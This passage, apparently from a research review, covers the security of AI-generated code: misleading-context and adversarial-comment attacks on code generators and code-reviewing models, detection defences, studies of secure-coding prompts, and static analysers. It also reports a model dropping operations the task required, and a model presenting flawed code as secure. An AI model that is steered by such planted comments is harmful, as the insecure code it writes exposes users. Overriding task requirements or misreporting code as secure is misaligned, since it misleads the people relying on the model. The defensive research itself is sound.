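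On average across the four models, misleading context raised the share of insecure output from 3.5 to 37.4 percent. The share rose from 0 to 68.7 percent for GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 0 to 40.0 percent for GPT-4, from 2.0 to 22.7 percent for CodeT5+ and from 12.0 to 18.3 percent for CodeLlama. The two commercial GPT models were the safest with neutral prompts but the easiest to mislead. Del Orbe and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may explain this, but they did not test that explanation.

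The average gives each model equal weight, although GPT-3.5-Turbo had half as many trials as CodeLlama. Weighting every trial equally gives a rise from about 5 to about 31 percent. The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Each of the five weaknesses had the same number of trials, so the average of their rates should equal the overall rate, but the average is about 25 percent and the overall rate is given as 37.4 percent. The increase is large by any of these calculations, but its exact size is uncertain.

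Distance offered limited protection. Misleading text more than 300 tokens from where the model was writing still succeeded in 22.7 percent of attempts, so a filter that cleans only the nearest lines would miss much of this text.

Del Orbe and colleagues tested eight ways of detecting an attack, four applied to the prompt and four to the generated code, on 560 trials they had set aside. They did not test comment removal. The table gives the share of attacks each method caught and the share of harmless cases it flagged by mistake.

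| Defence | What it looks for | Caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase scoring | Wording typical of misleading context | 68.2% | 0.0% |
| Semantic validation | Context that conflicts with the security requirements | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| Position monitoring | Suspicious phrases close to the new function | 62.9% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity analysis | Text that a language model finds improbable | 41.7% | 2.3% |
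| All prompt checks | | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| Static analysis | Flaws reported by analysers | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Pattern matching | Known insecure code structures | 38.7% | 0.0% |
| Taint analysis | Unchecked outside input reaching a sensitive operation | 29.4% | 1.2% |
| Differential comparison | Large differences from code written with clean context | 51.3% | 0.0% |
| All code checks | | 67.8% | 0.3% |
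| Both groups together | | 89.1% | 0.3% |

The combined system added about half a second per request. Its result is promising, but the researchers tuned the checks on the same kinds of attack they used in the test. Phrase scoring is especially vulnerable to attackers who choose different words, and the researchers acknowledge that attackers may adapt. The false-alarm rate is also imprecise, because 0.3 percent of at most 560 cases is one or two false alarms.

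Differential comparison is the check closest to comment removal. It generates the code a second time from clean context and flags the original if the two versions differ too much. In practice, the tool has no clean version of the prompt, but a comment filter could produce an approximate one. The main completion would still benefit from the comments, and the filtered one would be used only as a check. Some harmless comments also change the code a great deal, so this version could raise more false alarms than the table shows.

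### When the model reviews code

Comments can also mislead a model that looks for flaws in existing code. Thornton (2026) tested this in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think* with 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each written to contain one known vulnerability. Each program had up to eight versions with identical code. One version had no comments or docstrings, and the others had accurate, neutral, misleading or openly adversarial comments, or one of three more elaborate kinds of deception. Thornton wrote the elaborate versions for only 30 of the programs.

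Five of the eight models were commercial: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek Chat and Perplexity Sonar Pro. They found 89 to 96 percent of the flaws in the bare code. The other three, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B, found 53 to 72 percent. Thornton tested these three only on bare code and on code with adversarial comments.

Adversarial comments had no statistically significant effect on any model. Detection fell by about 4 points for Sonar Pro, rose by 4 for DeepSeek Chat and by 5 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and changed by 2 points or less for the rest. The elaborate deceptions worked no better. Thornton's explanation is that a comment can influence code the model has yet to write, but in a review the flaw is already visible in the code.

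With adversarial comments, Llama missed 12 flaws that it had found in the bare code and found 11 that it had missed, so its total fell by only one. Thornton ran each case only once, so the results don't show how many of these changes were due to the comments and how many to chance. The test could also fail to detect a five-point drop, which Thornton treats as the smallest that matters in practice. If comments had hidden five flaws in a hundred and revealed none, the result would still have fallen just short of the usual threshold for significance.

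Thornton's adversary wrote the comments in advance and never revised them. The commercial models missed 14 flaws only when these comments were present, and a prompt telling them to distrust all comments cut that number to 4. In *ALIBI* (2026), by contrast, Wu and Nita-Rotaru found that an adversary who adapted to the reviewing model did much better. They also found that instructions to distrust comments helped little, while filtering comments beforehand helped substantially more.

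Thornton also compared four defences on four of the commercial models. One removed all comments. Another ran the review twice, with and without comments, and combined the findings. A third added a static analyser's findings to the prompt, and a fourth warned the model about suspicious comments. The last column shows how many of 57 previously missed cases each defence recovered.

| Defence | Overall detection | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.2 | Sonar Pro | DeepSeek Chat | Missed cases recovered |
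|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment removal | 93.2% | 96.9% | 95.9% | 91.0% | 89.0% | 17 |
| Two reviews combined | 96.1% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 20 |
| Static-analysis findings | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.2% | 96.6% | 96.6% | 27 |
| Warnings about comments | 95.1% | 96.9% | 96.9% | 93.8% | 92.8% | 0 |

It is fairer to compare the defences with each other than with the four models' average of 92.5 percent without any defence. With the warnings, the models recovered none of the missed cases but still scored 95.1 percent, so the two figures must cover different cases. The defence tests included several kinds of adversarial comment, and the elaborate kinds appeared only on the 30 programs that most models found easier.

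Thornton concludes that comment removal hurts weaker models by taking away helpful context. The evidence comes mainly from DeepSeek Chat, which scored lowest of the commercial models on code without comments. Its detection rate was 93.0 percent with adversarial comments and 89.0 percent after removal, the same as its rate on code that never had comments. The three weakest models were not included in the defence tests. Compared with the warnings, which left the comments in place, removal made no difference to Claude Opus 4.6's detection rate but lowered GPT-5.2's by one point, Sonar Pro's by about three and DeepSeek Chat's by about four.

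The helpful context included comments Thornton wrote to deceive the model. A false assurance that a query is safe from SQL injection still mentions SQL injection, and may prompt the model to look for it. Thornton considered this possibility but found no firm evidence for it. Accurate comments could help for more ordinary reasons, but the removal test did not include them.

Adding static-analysis findings gave the best result, 96.9 percent, and recovered 27 of the 57 missed cases with a single review. The test overstated how well this defence would work in ordinary use, because Thornton had first confirmed that static analysis could detect every flaw in the set. In a real project, an analyser will miss some flaws, and the model would get no hint about them. Every program in the test was also vulnerable, so the study could not measure how often a mistaken alert would lead the model to report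 a flaw in secure code.

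## Asking for secure code in comments and prompts

A team that removes comments can still ask for secure code in the prompt or in a file of standing instructions, which the comment filter does not change. In studies, the effect of such requests ranges from almost none to the complete removal of a weakness, and depends largely on how precisely the request describes what to do.

### Five forms of request

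The examples in this table are all written for the shop's customer lookup.

| Form | Example | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| One-line comment | `# This code should be secure` | In the code, close to the gap |
| General reminder | "Follow security best practices." | Prompt or system message |
| Named weakness | "Avoid CWE-89, SQL injection." | Prompt or system message |
| Project instruction file | "Use parameterized queries for database access." | A file that the assistant loads with each request |
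| Self-written hint | "The email address could change the query." | The prompt, copied from the model's own earlier answer |

A comment suits a completion engine, while chat assistants and agents can also take standing instructions from a project file, such as Copilot's instructions file or Cursor's rules. Programmers then don't have to remember to ask for secure code each time. Because the file sits in the repository, a team should review changes to it as carefully as changes to code.

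A model can write its own security hints. The programmer first asks it which weaknesses the task might lead to, then gives it the task again with that list attached. The programmer needs no security knowledge, but the model may list the wrong weaknesses. Once there is code to analyse, a tool can also write a comment from an analyser's alert.

### A vague request and a specific one

A programmer might put either of these comments above the lookup:

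```python
# Make this function secure.
def find_customer(cursor, email):

# Pass email to the database as a query parameter.
# Never join it into the SQL text.
def find_customer(cursor, email):
```

With the first comment, the model has to work out what could go wrong, where, and how to prevent it. A mistake at any step leaves the flaw in place. It might take "secure" to mean checking the address:

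```python
if "@" not in email:
    raise ValueError("Invalid email address")
cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'")
```

This code is just as vulnerable to SQL injection as the original version B, although it looks more careful. A stricter check would also be a poor fix, because a valid email address can contain an apostrophe.

The second comment specifies the value, the operation and the form the code must take, and it describes the line that should come next. Version A satisfies the comment and version B does not, so a reviewer can quickly see whether the model complied.

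A specific request covers only the mistake it names. For example, a comment asking for placeholders doesn't cover sorting by a column the visitor chooses, because a placeholder can stand for a value but not for a column name. The code then needs another safeguard, such as picking the column from a fixed list. The programmer also has to know about SQL injection to write the comment. General reminders and hints the model writes for itself are meant to work without that knowledge.

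### General reminders

In the experiment by Jenko and colleagues, the comment "This code should be secure" lowered the vulnerability rate from 76 to 62 percent while a comment planted by an attacker worked against it. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, found a smaller effect even though no attacker was involved. They gave 50 programming tasks to five models, with and without a system message that asked for security best practices, protection against integer overflow and production-ready code. The mean vulnerability rate fell from 64.8 to 60.8 percent.

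| Model | Without the security prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 66% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60% | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68% | 70% |

Each model wrote 50 programs per condition, so a difference of one program is two percentage points. Across all five models, vulnerable programs fell by ten, from 162 to 152, and Mistral Large accounted for six of those ten. Password handling and cryptography improved modestly. Memory allocation in C barely changed, although the prompt mentioned the integer overflows that cause problems there.

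The security oracle was COBALT, a tool made by the company that Blain and Noiseux founded. It looks for suspicious patterns and then, where it can, uses a mathematical solver to search for an input that triggers the flaw. A typical finding is a C program that reserves memory for *n* numbers without checking *n*. If *n* is large enough, the computed size wraps round to a small number, and the program reserves too little memory.

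COBALT lets *n* take any value, even if a real program would keep it small, and it assumes 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes in 64 bits, so the same overflow needs a far larger *n*. However, Blain and Noiseux confirmed six of seven selected findings by running the code. Still, a reminder has little chance of helping under a test this strict, because the model has to write an explicit overflow check that most C programmers omit.

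Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Security in LLM Code Generation through Real-World Risk Scenarios*, report much larger gains. Their benchmark has 1,350 pairs of prompts in nine languages, and they ran each prompt five times on eight models. Experts judged the code with help from static analysers and GPT-5. More than 56 percent of each model's code was vulnerable with the original prompts. Security-aware prompts reduced the vulnerability rate by 37 to 45 percent, with the smallest reduction for the small model Qwen3-4B and the largest for Claude Sonnet 4.

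The poster doesn't say whether these are relative reductions or percentage points. A 45 percent relative reduction from 60 percent would leave 33 percent of the code vulnerable, while a 45-point drop would leave 15 percent.

The security-aware prompts also did more than remind the model to write secure code. In the published example, the original prompt already includes the instruction to "ensure that the code is secure", and the improved one adds a list of risks common in Python, such as command injection, so the example compares a vague request with a more specific one. For other tasks, the researchers added details about where the code would run.

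The improvement was smallest where the requested function conflicted with security, such as when the prompt asked for code that switched off certificate checks. For these prompts, the researchers reworded the task itself to make it compatible with secure practice, but the net gain still fell to 12 percentage points, and up to 19 percent of outputs went from secure to vulnerable.

Some of those regressions are probably due to chance. The researchers generated each answer separately, with a high randomness setting. If a model answered every prompt securely half the time, running each prompt twice would produce about 25 percent "regressions" and 25 percent "improvements". These random changes tend to cancel out, so the net gain is more reliable than the number of regressions.

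### Naming the weakness in a large project

Short tasks make security requests look easier to follow than they are in a real codebase. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark built from 186 features that human programmers had implemented insecurely and later fixed. The projects average 236,000 lines of code, and a reference solution edits about 175 lines. One set of tests checks whether each solution works, and another checks for the original flaw. The researchers reviewed the security tests by hand and rewrote those that would have rejected a different but equally secure solution.

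They compared three requests for secure code using Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, a program that lets a model explore a project, edit files and run tests. The first was a general reminder to consider security. The second asked the agent to choose likely weaknesses from a list of CWEs and then write the code with those in mind. The third named the CWE that the task was designed to test.

| Request | Solutions that worked | Worked and were secure | Secure share of working solutions |
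|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 (57.0%) | 22 (11.8%) | 21% |
| Weaknesses chosen by the agent | 93 (50.0%) | 27 (14.5%) | 29% |
| True weakness named | 103 (55.4%) | 28 (15.1%) | 27% |

Naming the true weakness produced six more secure solutions than the general reminder, but three fewer working ones. Letting the agent choose produced five more secure solutions, but 13 fewer working ones. Differences of five or six tasks out of 186 could be due to chance. Every condition in the study included a reminder, so the results can't show whether the general reminder helped.

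The agent often failed to predict the weakness in a task, even though it chose about seven per task and there was usually only one to find. Among working solutions, its list included an average of 67 percent of the true weaknesses when the code was secure and 56 percent when it was not. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent may focus on security at the expense of ordinary requirements, which would explain the lost solutions.

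A reminder to write secure code may tell an agent little about what the code needs. In one task, the agent had to write the function that checks passwords in Django, a popular framework for building websites. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. The agent's version returned immediately in that case, and an attacker could use the difference in timing to find out which usernames exist. The code worked and contained no obviously dangerous operation. A request for secure code doesn't mention response times, and even an agent given the name of the weakness would still have to work out which branch of the function needs the extra calculation.

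### Hints written for the task

Besides naming a weakness, a hint can explain how it could arise in the code at hand. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of hint on eight models, using Python tasks from three benchmarks: 1,071 from SecCodePLT, 121 from SecurityEval and 321 from CyberSecEval. CodeQL checked whether the code contained the weakness each task was meant to test.

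For the first kind of hint, the model itself listed five possible weaknesses. The second gave only the correct CWE number and name. The third, written by GPT-4o, explained how the weakness might appear in that task. The table shows the change in the rate of the target weakness, in percentage points, compared with a prompt that did not mention security.

| Hint | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
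|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written, average of eight models | −2.8 | −1.1 | −1.7 |
| Self-written, GPT-4o | −12.4 | −12.4 | −8.4 |
| Correct CWE name, average | −3.7 | −5.3 | −1.6 |
| Correct CWE name, GPT-4o | −13.8 | −15.7 | −7.8 |
| Task-specific, average | −4.4 | −7.1 | −1.2 |
| Task-specific, GPT-4o | −13.9 | −17.3 | −9.3 |

Naming the correct weakness helped most on SecurityEval, where the average improvement rose from 1.1 points with self-written hints to 5.3 with the correct name. Explaining the weakness added a little more on two benchmarks and nothing on the third. CyberSecEval's tasks are longer and usually prone to several weaknesses. A hint about one didn't prevent the others, so the share of programs with any weakness barely changed.

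A wrong hint can make code less secure. On SecurityEval, GPT-3.5-Turbo's own list missed the target weakness in 70 tasks, where the rate of that weakness rose from 4.3 percent (3 programs) to 22.9 percent (16 programs). On the same benchmark, hints that named the right weakness and described it accurately cut the rate by an average of 14.7 percentage points across the eight models. The tasks may explain part of this difference, since a model that can describe a weakness accurately probably also knows how to avoid it.

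Yan and colleagues did not run functional tests, so their results can't show whether hints led to less working code, as hints seem to have done in SusVibes.

### Checklists and prompts written by the model

In *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies*, Soltanian Fard Jahromi, Tahir and colleagues (2026) tested requests made after the model had written an insecure first draft. They used ten short web-programming tasks in Python, JavaScript, Java and Go, with ten samples per task from each of five models. They analyzed the code with CodeQL, supplemented by a script for weaknesses it missed in Go and by manual checks.

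They tried three prompts. The first showed the model its insecure draft and told it not to write code like that. The second was a checklist of practices, such as validating input and preventing cross-site scripting. The third had the model write its own detailed instructions for secure coding and then follow them. The table gives the reduction in the number of samples with at least one weakness, averaged over the four languages.

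| Model | Insecure example | Checklist | Model-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 22.5% | 42.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 | 11.5% | 41.5% | 50.0% |
| o4-mini | 11.0% | 37.3% | 41.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.8% | 27.5% | 46.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 4.0% | 30.8% | 39.8% |

The insecure example helped least, perhaps because it showed the model more insecure code. In JavaScript, it increased the number of weak samples for three of the five models.

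SQL injection was the easiest weakness to remove. The checklist eliminated it for every model except GPT-5, and the model-written prompt eliminated it for all of them. The published checklist does not mention SQL, but these models have evidently learned the standard fix well enough that a prompt to validate and clean input can elicit it. A general request may therefore be enough for a familiar weakness with a one-line fix.

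Poor input validation and missing limits on the number of requests were much harder to fix, and the model-written prompt reduced neither by more than half. No standard line of code fixes either problem. A programmer has to decide what input the application should accept and how many requests are reasonable, and the checklist doesn't include those decisions. Some of the added checking code also raised new alerts about input validation.

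Some code passed fewer functional tests after revision. On Python tasks, GPT-5's code passed 96 percent of tests before revision and 83 percent after revision with the checklist. The pass rate for DeepSeek's Go code fell from 67 to 48 percent with the model-written prompt. GPT-6 Sol wrote these tests from the task descriptions, so they may have missed other failures.

### When weaknesses change type

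Asking for secure code can change the kinds of flaw in the code even when the vulnerability rate stays almost unchanged. In *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces*, Urmi, Pourleyli and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 424 Python tasks with increasingly detailed system messages. When the message asked only for correct solutions, GPT-4o wrote no code for 338 tasks. Adding rules about style and output format cut that number to 44. The researchers therefore used the prompt with these rules as the security baseline, and added requests to follow secure coding practice and to expect malicious users.

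Bandit or CodeQL flagged 76.3 percent of GPT-4o's programs with the formatted prompt and 72.0 percent with the most security-focused one. The share of Bandit's findings rated high-severity fell from 20.8 to 13.6 percent, while the low-severity share rose from 32.0 to 43.5 percent. Findings about running text as code (CWE-94) fell from 10.1 to 4.1 percent of the total, but those about operating-system commands (CWE-78) rose from 43.9 to 49.7 percent.

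The title overstates the result, since the flagged share fell for both models, from 75.0 to 65.0 percent for Llama. Llama also failed to produce valid code for 150 tasks with the last prompt, up from 51, so its two figures cover different sets of tasks. The figures for individual weaknesses are shares of all findings, and a share can rise because other findings became rarer. Some of the shift in severity is probably an improvement, because GPT-4o sometimes replaced a call that passes text to the system's command shell with Python's `subprocess` module, which is safer when used properly. Bandit gives a low-severity alert just for importing that module.

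Many of the tasks explicitly asked for an unsafe operation, which also limited what a request for secure code could achieve. In a sample of 15, GPT-4o removed or replaced something the task required in 3 cases with the formatted prompt, and in 9 or 10 with the security prompts. It might avoid Python's `eval`, which runs any text as code, even though the task had asked for it. A programmer might welcome that change, but it departs from the instructions and can break a program that depends on the original behaviour.

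### Wording and position

An ordinary task description often contains security requirements without using the word "security". "Let users download a file only if they own it" includes an access rule, and a programmer who shortens the sentence may delete that rule. *The Language of Security* (Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues, 2026) studied such deletions by removing one phrase at a time from 150 task descriptions, which gave 4,320 variants for each of three languages. Three open models, Qwen 2.5 32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2 72B, wrote the programs, and CodeQL scanned them.

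About 39 percent of the Python programs were vulnerable with the original descriptions and 43 percent with the shortened ones. For two of the models, removing a verb phrase, which may contain an instruction such as "validate", raised the risk by 12 to 15 percent relative to other removals. Almost none of the C programs raised an alert, so the study provides little evidence about C.

The position of the removed text appeared to matter more. In Java, vulnerable code was 1.6 to 2.3 times as likely after removals from the opening sentence as after removals elsewhere. In Python, the risk was higher for removals towards the end of the description, and for some late sentences, every program generated after a removal was vulnerable.

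The Python pattern may have a simpler cause. Only long descriptions have a sixth or seventh sentence, so those results come from a few tasks. If the models write insecure code for these tasks anyway, any change near the end will appear to make the code less secure. Comparing each variant with the full version of the same description would rule this out, but Cicalese and colleagues compared each group of variants with all the others.

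The study also removed words from the task and never moved a security request, so it doesn't show where a request works best. It gives some reason to keep words such as "valid", "authorized" and "only if" when shortening a prompt.

### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing percentage points with relative changes. Blain and Noiseux's drop from 64.8 to 60.8 percent is 4 percentage points, or a relative reduction of 6 percent. The 41.5 percent that Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues report for GPT-5 with a checklist is a relative reduction. In SusVibes, the rise in secure solutions from 11.8 to 15.1 percent is 3.3 points, but a relative increase of more than a quarter.

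The studies also started from different prompts. Yan and colleagues' prompts did not mention security, while Zhao and colleagues' already included a general reminder. The first study measured the gain from adding a reminder and the second the gain from making one more specific, so one result cannot be used to predict the other.

Even with the same programs and analyser, requests for secure code appear less effective when a study counts every alert than when it counts only those for the weakness named in the request. With task-specific hints on CyberSecEval, GPT-4o's rate for the target weakness fell by more than half, from 17.1 to 7.8 percent. The share of its programs with any weakness fell by less than a quarter, from 37.7 to 29.3 percent.

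Results depend on the task because some flaws have a standard local fix and others don't. A model can replace joined strings with a placeholder in one line. To fix the Django login, it had to detect a timing difference between two branches, and to protect a memory calculation in C, it had to add a check that most examples in its training data probably lack. The tasks used by Urmi and colleagues often required the dangerous operation itself, and in those cases no solution could do the task without triggering an alert.

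### Do stronger models make reminders work?

Reminders may become effective as models get better at following instructions. The best support for this comes from Yan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o gained more than any other model from task-specific hints on all three benchmarks, while CodeLlama-7B gained almost nothing. Without GPT-4o, the average effect of self-written hints would shrink to a drop of 1.4 points on SecCodePLT, a drop of 0.7 on CyberSecEval and a rise of 0.5 on SecurityEval.

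But GPT-4o also had more room to improve on SecCodePLT, where its rate without hints was 15.0 percent, the highest of the eight models. With its own hints, its rate fell to 2.6 percent, about the same as the older GPT-3.5-Turbo's 2.4 percent with its hints.

Model size alone did not help either. The 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama are otherwise similar, so comparing them is fairer than comparing models from different families. Task-specific hints changed the smaller model's rate by −0.5, 0.0 and +2.2 points on the three benchmarks and the larger model's by −0.6, −1.2 and +1.6.

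In other studies, the benefit does not rise steadily with model strength. GPT-5 gained less than the older GPT-4.1 from all three prompts tested by Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues, and only about half as much from the insecure example. In Ma and colleagues' study, Qwen3-4B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, got most of the benefit that Claude Sonnet 4 did. In SusVibes, Claude Sonnet 4 produced only 28 secure solutions after being told the true weakness.

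A model probably needs a certain ability to follow instructions before asking it for secure code has much effect. Beyond that point, these studies give little reason to expect each new model to respond better than the last. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the models of late 2026.

### The OpenSSF guide

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) publishes a guide to writing instructions for code assistants. Balter and Wheeler (2025) explain in *New OpenSSF Guidance on AI Code Assistant Instructions* that the foundation created it because an assistant's results depend heavily on what the programmer asks for. The guide recommends concise, specific and actionable instructions and provides a long sample to copy from. The sample covers databases, passwords, third-party packages, containers, cloud services and several programming languages.

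Programmers are not meant to paste in the whole sample. The guide warns that irrelevant rules can lead the assistant to add unnecessary or even incorrect code to guard against attacks that can't happen. The shop's website doesn't need advice on C buffers or mobile storage. Its instruction file could be as short as this:

```text
Use parameterized queries for all database access.
Choose column names for sorting from a fixed list.
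Escape customer-supplied text before putting it in HTML.
Read passwords and API keys from environment variables.
Do not show internal error details to visitors.
```

Each line names an action that a reviewer can check. Experiments by Yan and colleagues give this approach some support, since accurate hints generally helped and irrelevant ones sometimes did harm. But a fixed list can't anticipate every flaw. The sample tells the assistant to compare passwords and tokens in constant time, which comes close to covering the Django problem. In that case, though, the agent skipped the password calculation altogether, so it could have followed the rule and still revealed which usernames exist.

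The guide does not currently recommend telling the assistant to act as a security expert, because in some experiments this often led to poor or worse results, but it leaves the question open. It does recommend following up by asking the assistant to find problems in its answer, and then asking it to fix them. Blain and Noiseux's results suggest that this could help. When they returned 89 vulnerable programs to the models that had written them and asked for a security review, the models recognised 70 as vulnerable. Because all 89 programs were vulnerable, the test doesn't show how often a model would also wrongly flag secure code and change it unnecessarily.

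The sample includes an instruction to "run or simulate" tools such as CodeQL and Bandit and to revise the code until it passes. Running the tools produces real alerts, but a simulated scan is only the model's prediction of what they would report, so code that passes it may still fail the real scan.

OpenSSF bases its advice on expert opinion and published research, and invites others to test the advice. The experiments described here all put the request for secure code in a prompt or system message for a single task, not in a project instruction file, so they don't show how well an assistant follows such a file over a long session with many competing instructions.

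## Scanning generated code with a static analyser

A model may generate insecure code even when asked for secure code, so a team also needs to check the result. A static analyser applies the same rules regardless of who wrote the code or what comments the prompt contained. It can catch a flaw that comment removal and security instructions failed to prevent, if it has a rule for that flaw.

Static analysers cover some weaknesses and languages better than others. Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026), in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, reviewed 246 analysers that researchers had published by the end of 2024. Together these tools can detect 161 types of weakness, but most concentrate on a few familiar ones, such as injection flaws and memory errors. Ninety-nine of the tools work on C or C++, 86 on Java, and only six on Python, the language that most studies of generated code use.

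### Syntax trees and code patterns

Bandit, which scans only Python, parses each file into a syntax tree, a diagram of how the parts of the program fit together. The database call in version B of the shop's customer lookup looks roughly like this:

```text
call: cursor.execute
  argument: joined text
    "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '"
    email
    "'"
```

One of Bandit's rules flags text that resembles an SQL command and that the program assembles from pieces. It flags version B but not version A, which passes one complete string with a placeholder. The rule works on the syntax tree, so an SQL command quoted in a comment doesn't trigger it. But it doesn't check where the pieces come from, so Bandit raises the same alert if a programmer joins in a table name that is fixed elsewhere in the code, even though no visitor can change that name.

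Semgrep works on many languages, and its rules look like the code they are meant to find. A team could write this one for the shop:

```yaml
rules:
  - id: joined-sql
    languages: [python]
    severity: ERROR
    message: Pass values as query parameters.
    pattern: $CURSOR.execute("..." + $VALUE + "...")
```

`$CURSOR` and `$VALUE` stand for any expression, and `"..."` stands for any string. The rule finds version B whatever the variables are called. It misses the same mistake if the programmer builds the string another way, or builds the query on one line and runs it on the next, so a good rule lists many variants. Semgrep can also track data through a program, but many of its rules only match patterns like this one.

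### Following the email address to the database

CodeQL can check whether text from a visitor actually reaches a dangerous operation. A rule of this kind lists sources, where untrusted data enters the program, and sinks, where such data could do harm. It can also list sanitisers, steps that make the data safe. The method is called taint analysis, a form of data-flow analysis. Here is the lookup with the web page that uses it:

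```text
 1  @app.route("/customer")
 2  def customer_page():
 3      email = request.args["email"]
 4      row = find_customer(cursor, email)
 5      return show_customer(row)
 6
 7  def find_customer(cursor, email):
 8      query = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE email = '" + email + "'"
 9      cursor.execute(query)
10      return cursor.fetchone()
```

The analysis goes as follows:

1. CodeQL reads the whole project and stores its functions, calls and variables in a relational database. The rule is a query on that database.
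2. `request.args` holds text from the web address, which the visitor controls. The rule lists it as a source, so CodeQL marks `email` on line 3 as untrusted.
3. Line 4 passes the value to `find_customer`, and the mark moves to the parameter on line 7.
4. Line 8 joins the untrusted value into a longer string, which makes `query` untrusted too.
5. Line 9 passes `query` to `execute` as the SQL command. The rule lists that argument as a sink, so CodeQL raises an alert and shows the path from line 3 to line 9.

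Version A passes the email address to `execute` as a separate argument, which is not a sink, so the analyser raises no alert. If the code instead let the visitor choose a sort column and picked its name from a fixed list, a rule that recognised the list as a sanitiser would stop tracking the data there.

The Semgrep pattern above would miss the flaw in this program because line 9 contains only a variable. Bandit would flag line 8. CodeQL would find the flaw here but would probably miss it in a file that contained only `find_customer`, since nothing in that file shows where `email` comes from. Many benchmark tasks require only a single function, so a data-flow tool may do worse on them than on a complete project.

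The lists of sources and sinks also have gaps. If the shop sends its queries through an in-house function in a library that CodeQL can't analyse, someone has to add that function to the list of sinks. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, cite earlier work in which FlowDroid, a mature taint analyser for Android, produced both false alarms and misses because its fixed lists took no account of what each kind of app does.

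### Time and blind spots

Bandit and simple Semgrep rules usually need only seconds to scan a few files, so they can run every time a programmer saves. CodeQL has to build a database of the code first, and for a language such as C++ it normally does this while the program compiles. This can take many minutes on a large project, so CodeQL is better suited to checking each proposed change than each AI suggestion.

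Even a fast scan adds a lot of time when a tool repeats it often enough. Lunghi and colleagues ran Semgrep after every completed line in their experiment on returning alerts to the model. DeepSeek-V4.1-flash normally wrote a program in 1.2 to 3.0 seconds. With the scans and restarts, one version of the method took 3.4 to 9.6 times as long, although the model wrote at most 1.7 times as many tokens.

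More time does not help with flaws that have no recognisable pattern. This page shows a customer's order:

```python
@app.route("/orders/<int:order_id>")
def order_page(order_id):
    cursor.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE id = %s", (order_id,))
    return show_order(cursor.fetchone())
```

The query uses a placeholder, so it is safe from SQL injection. But any visitor can read any order by changing the number in the address, because the code never checks who owns the order. A general rule can't flag the missing check, since the same code would be correct for a page of product descriptions. Lunghi and colleagues say pattern rules also cannot detect faulty business logic or flaws that depend on how the program runs. An example of faulty business logic is a shop that accepts an order for minus three shirts and pays the customer, while the timing difference in the Django login function is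 a flaw that depends on how the program runs.

A team can close some of these gaps by writing its own rules. If every page that shows an order is supposed to call a function named `require_owner`, a short Semgrep rule can find the pages that don't. The rule works only because the team has agreed to do this check through one named function.

### Accuracy on 1,080 generated programs

Measuring how many flaws analysers miss requires inspecting the code without relying on them. Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) did this in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* for 1,080 Python programs by GPT-4o, ten for each of 108 tasks. The model had already criticised and revised its own code. One reviewer examined every program and another examined one per task, and they agreed closely. The reviewers judged 39 percent of the programs vulnerable to the weakness that the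 task was designed to test.

CodeQL had a recall of 0.34 and a precision of 0.67. In numbers of programs, this means:

- About 421 of the 1,080 programs were insecure.
- CodeQL caught 0.34 × 421, or about 143, and missed the other 278.
- Those 143 made up 67 percent of the programs it flagged, so it flagged about 213 in all, and about 70 of them were false alarms.

The same calculation works for Semgrep and for programs that both tools flagged. The last row follows from the other three.

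| A program counts as flagged if | Insecure, caught | Insecure, missed | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQL flags it | 143 | 278 | 70 | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep flags it | 227 | 194 | 210 | 54% | 52% |
| Both flag it | 126 | 295 | 40 | 30% | 76% |
| Either flags it | 244 | 177 | 240 | 58% | 50% |

If a team had blocked every program that CodeQL flagged, about 867 programs would have passed, and 278 of them would still have been insecure. This would have lowered the vulnerability rate from 39 to 32 percent and blocked about one secure program in nine. Blocking the programs that Semgrep flagged would have lowered the rate to about 30 percent but blocked nearly a third of the secure programs.

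Overall totals can hide errors like these. Semgrep classified 60 percent of the programs as secure and the reviewers 61 percent, but the two sets of programs were quite different. The paper reports that 65 percent of Semgrep's verdicts and 61 percent of CodeQL's were correct, but its recall and precision figures imply about 63 and 68 percent. A scanner that never raised an alert would have been right about 61 percent of the programs. CodeQL's reported accuracy was no better than that, and neither tool did more than about 7 points better on either set of figures.

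The reviewers checked each program only for its task's target weakness. Both tools often reported other weaknesses, but nobody checked whether those reports were correct, so a program counted as secure here may contain a different flaw. The self-criticism step may also have removed the easiest flaws before the scan. Both tools passed one program that was meant to redirect visitors only to addresses on its own site, although a specially written address could get past its check. GPT-4o also often presented this code as secure, and corrected it only when the researchers pointed out the particular risk.

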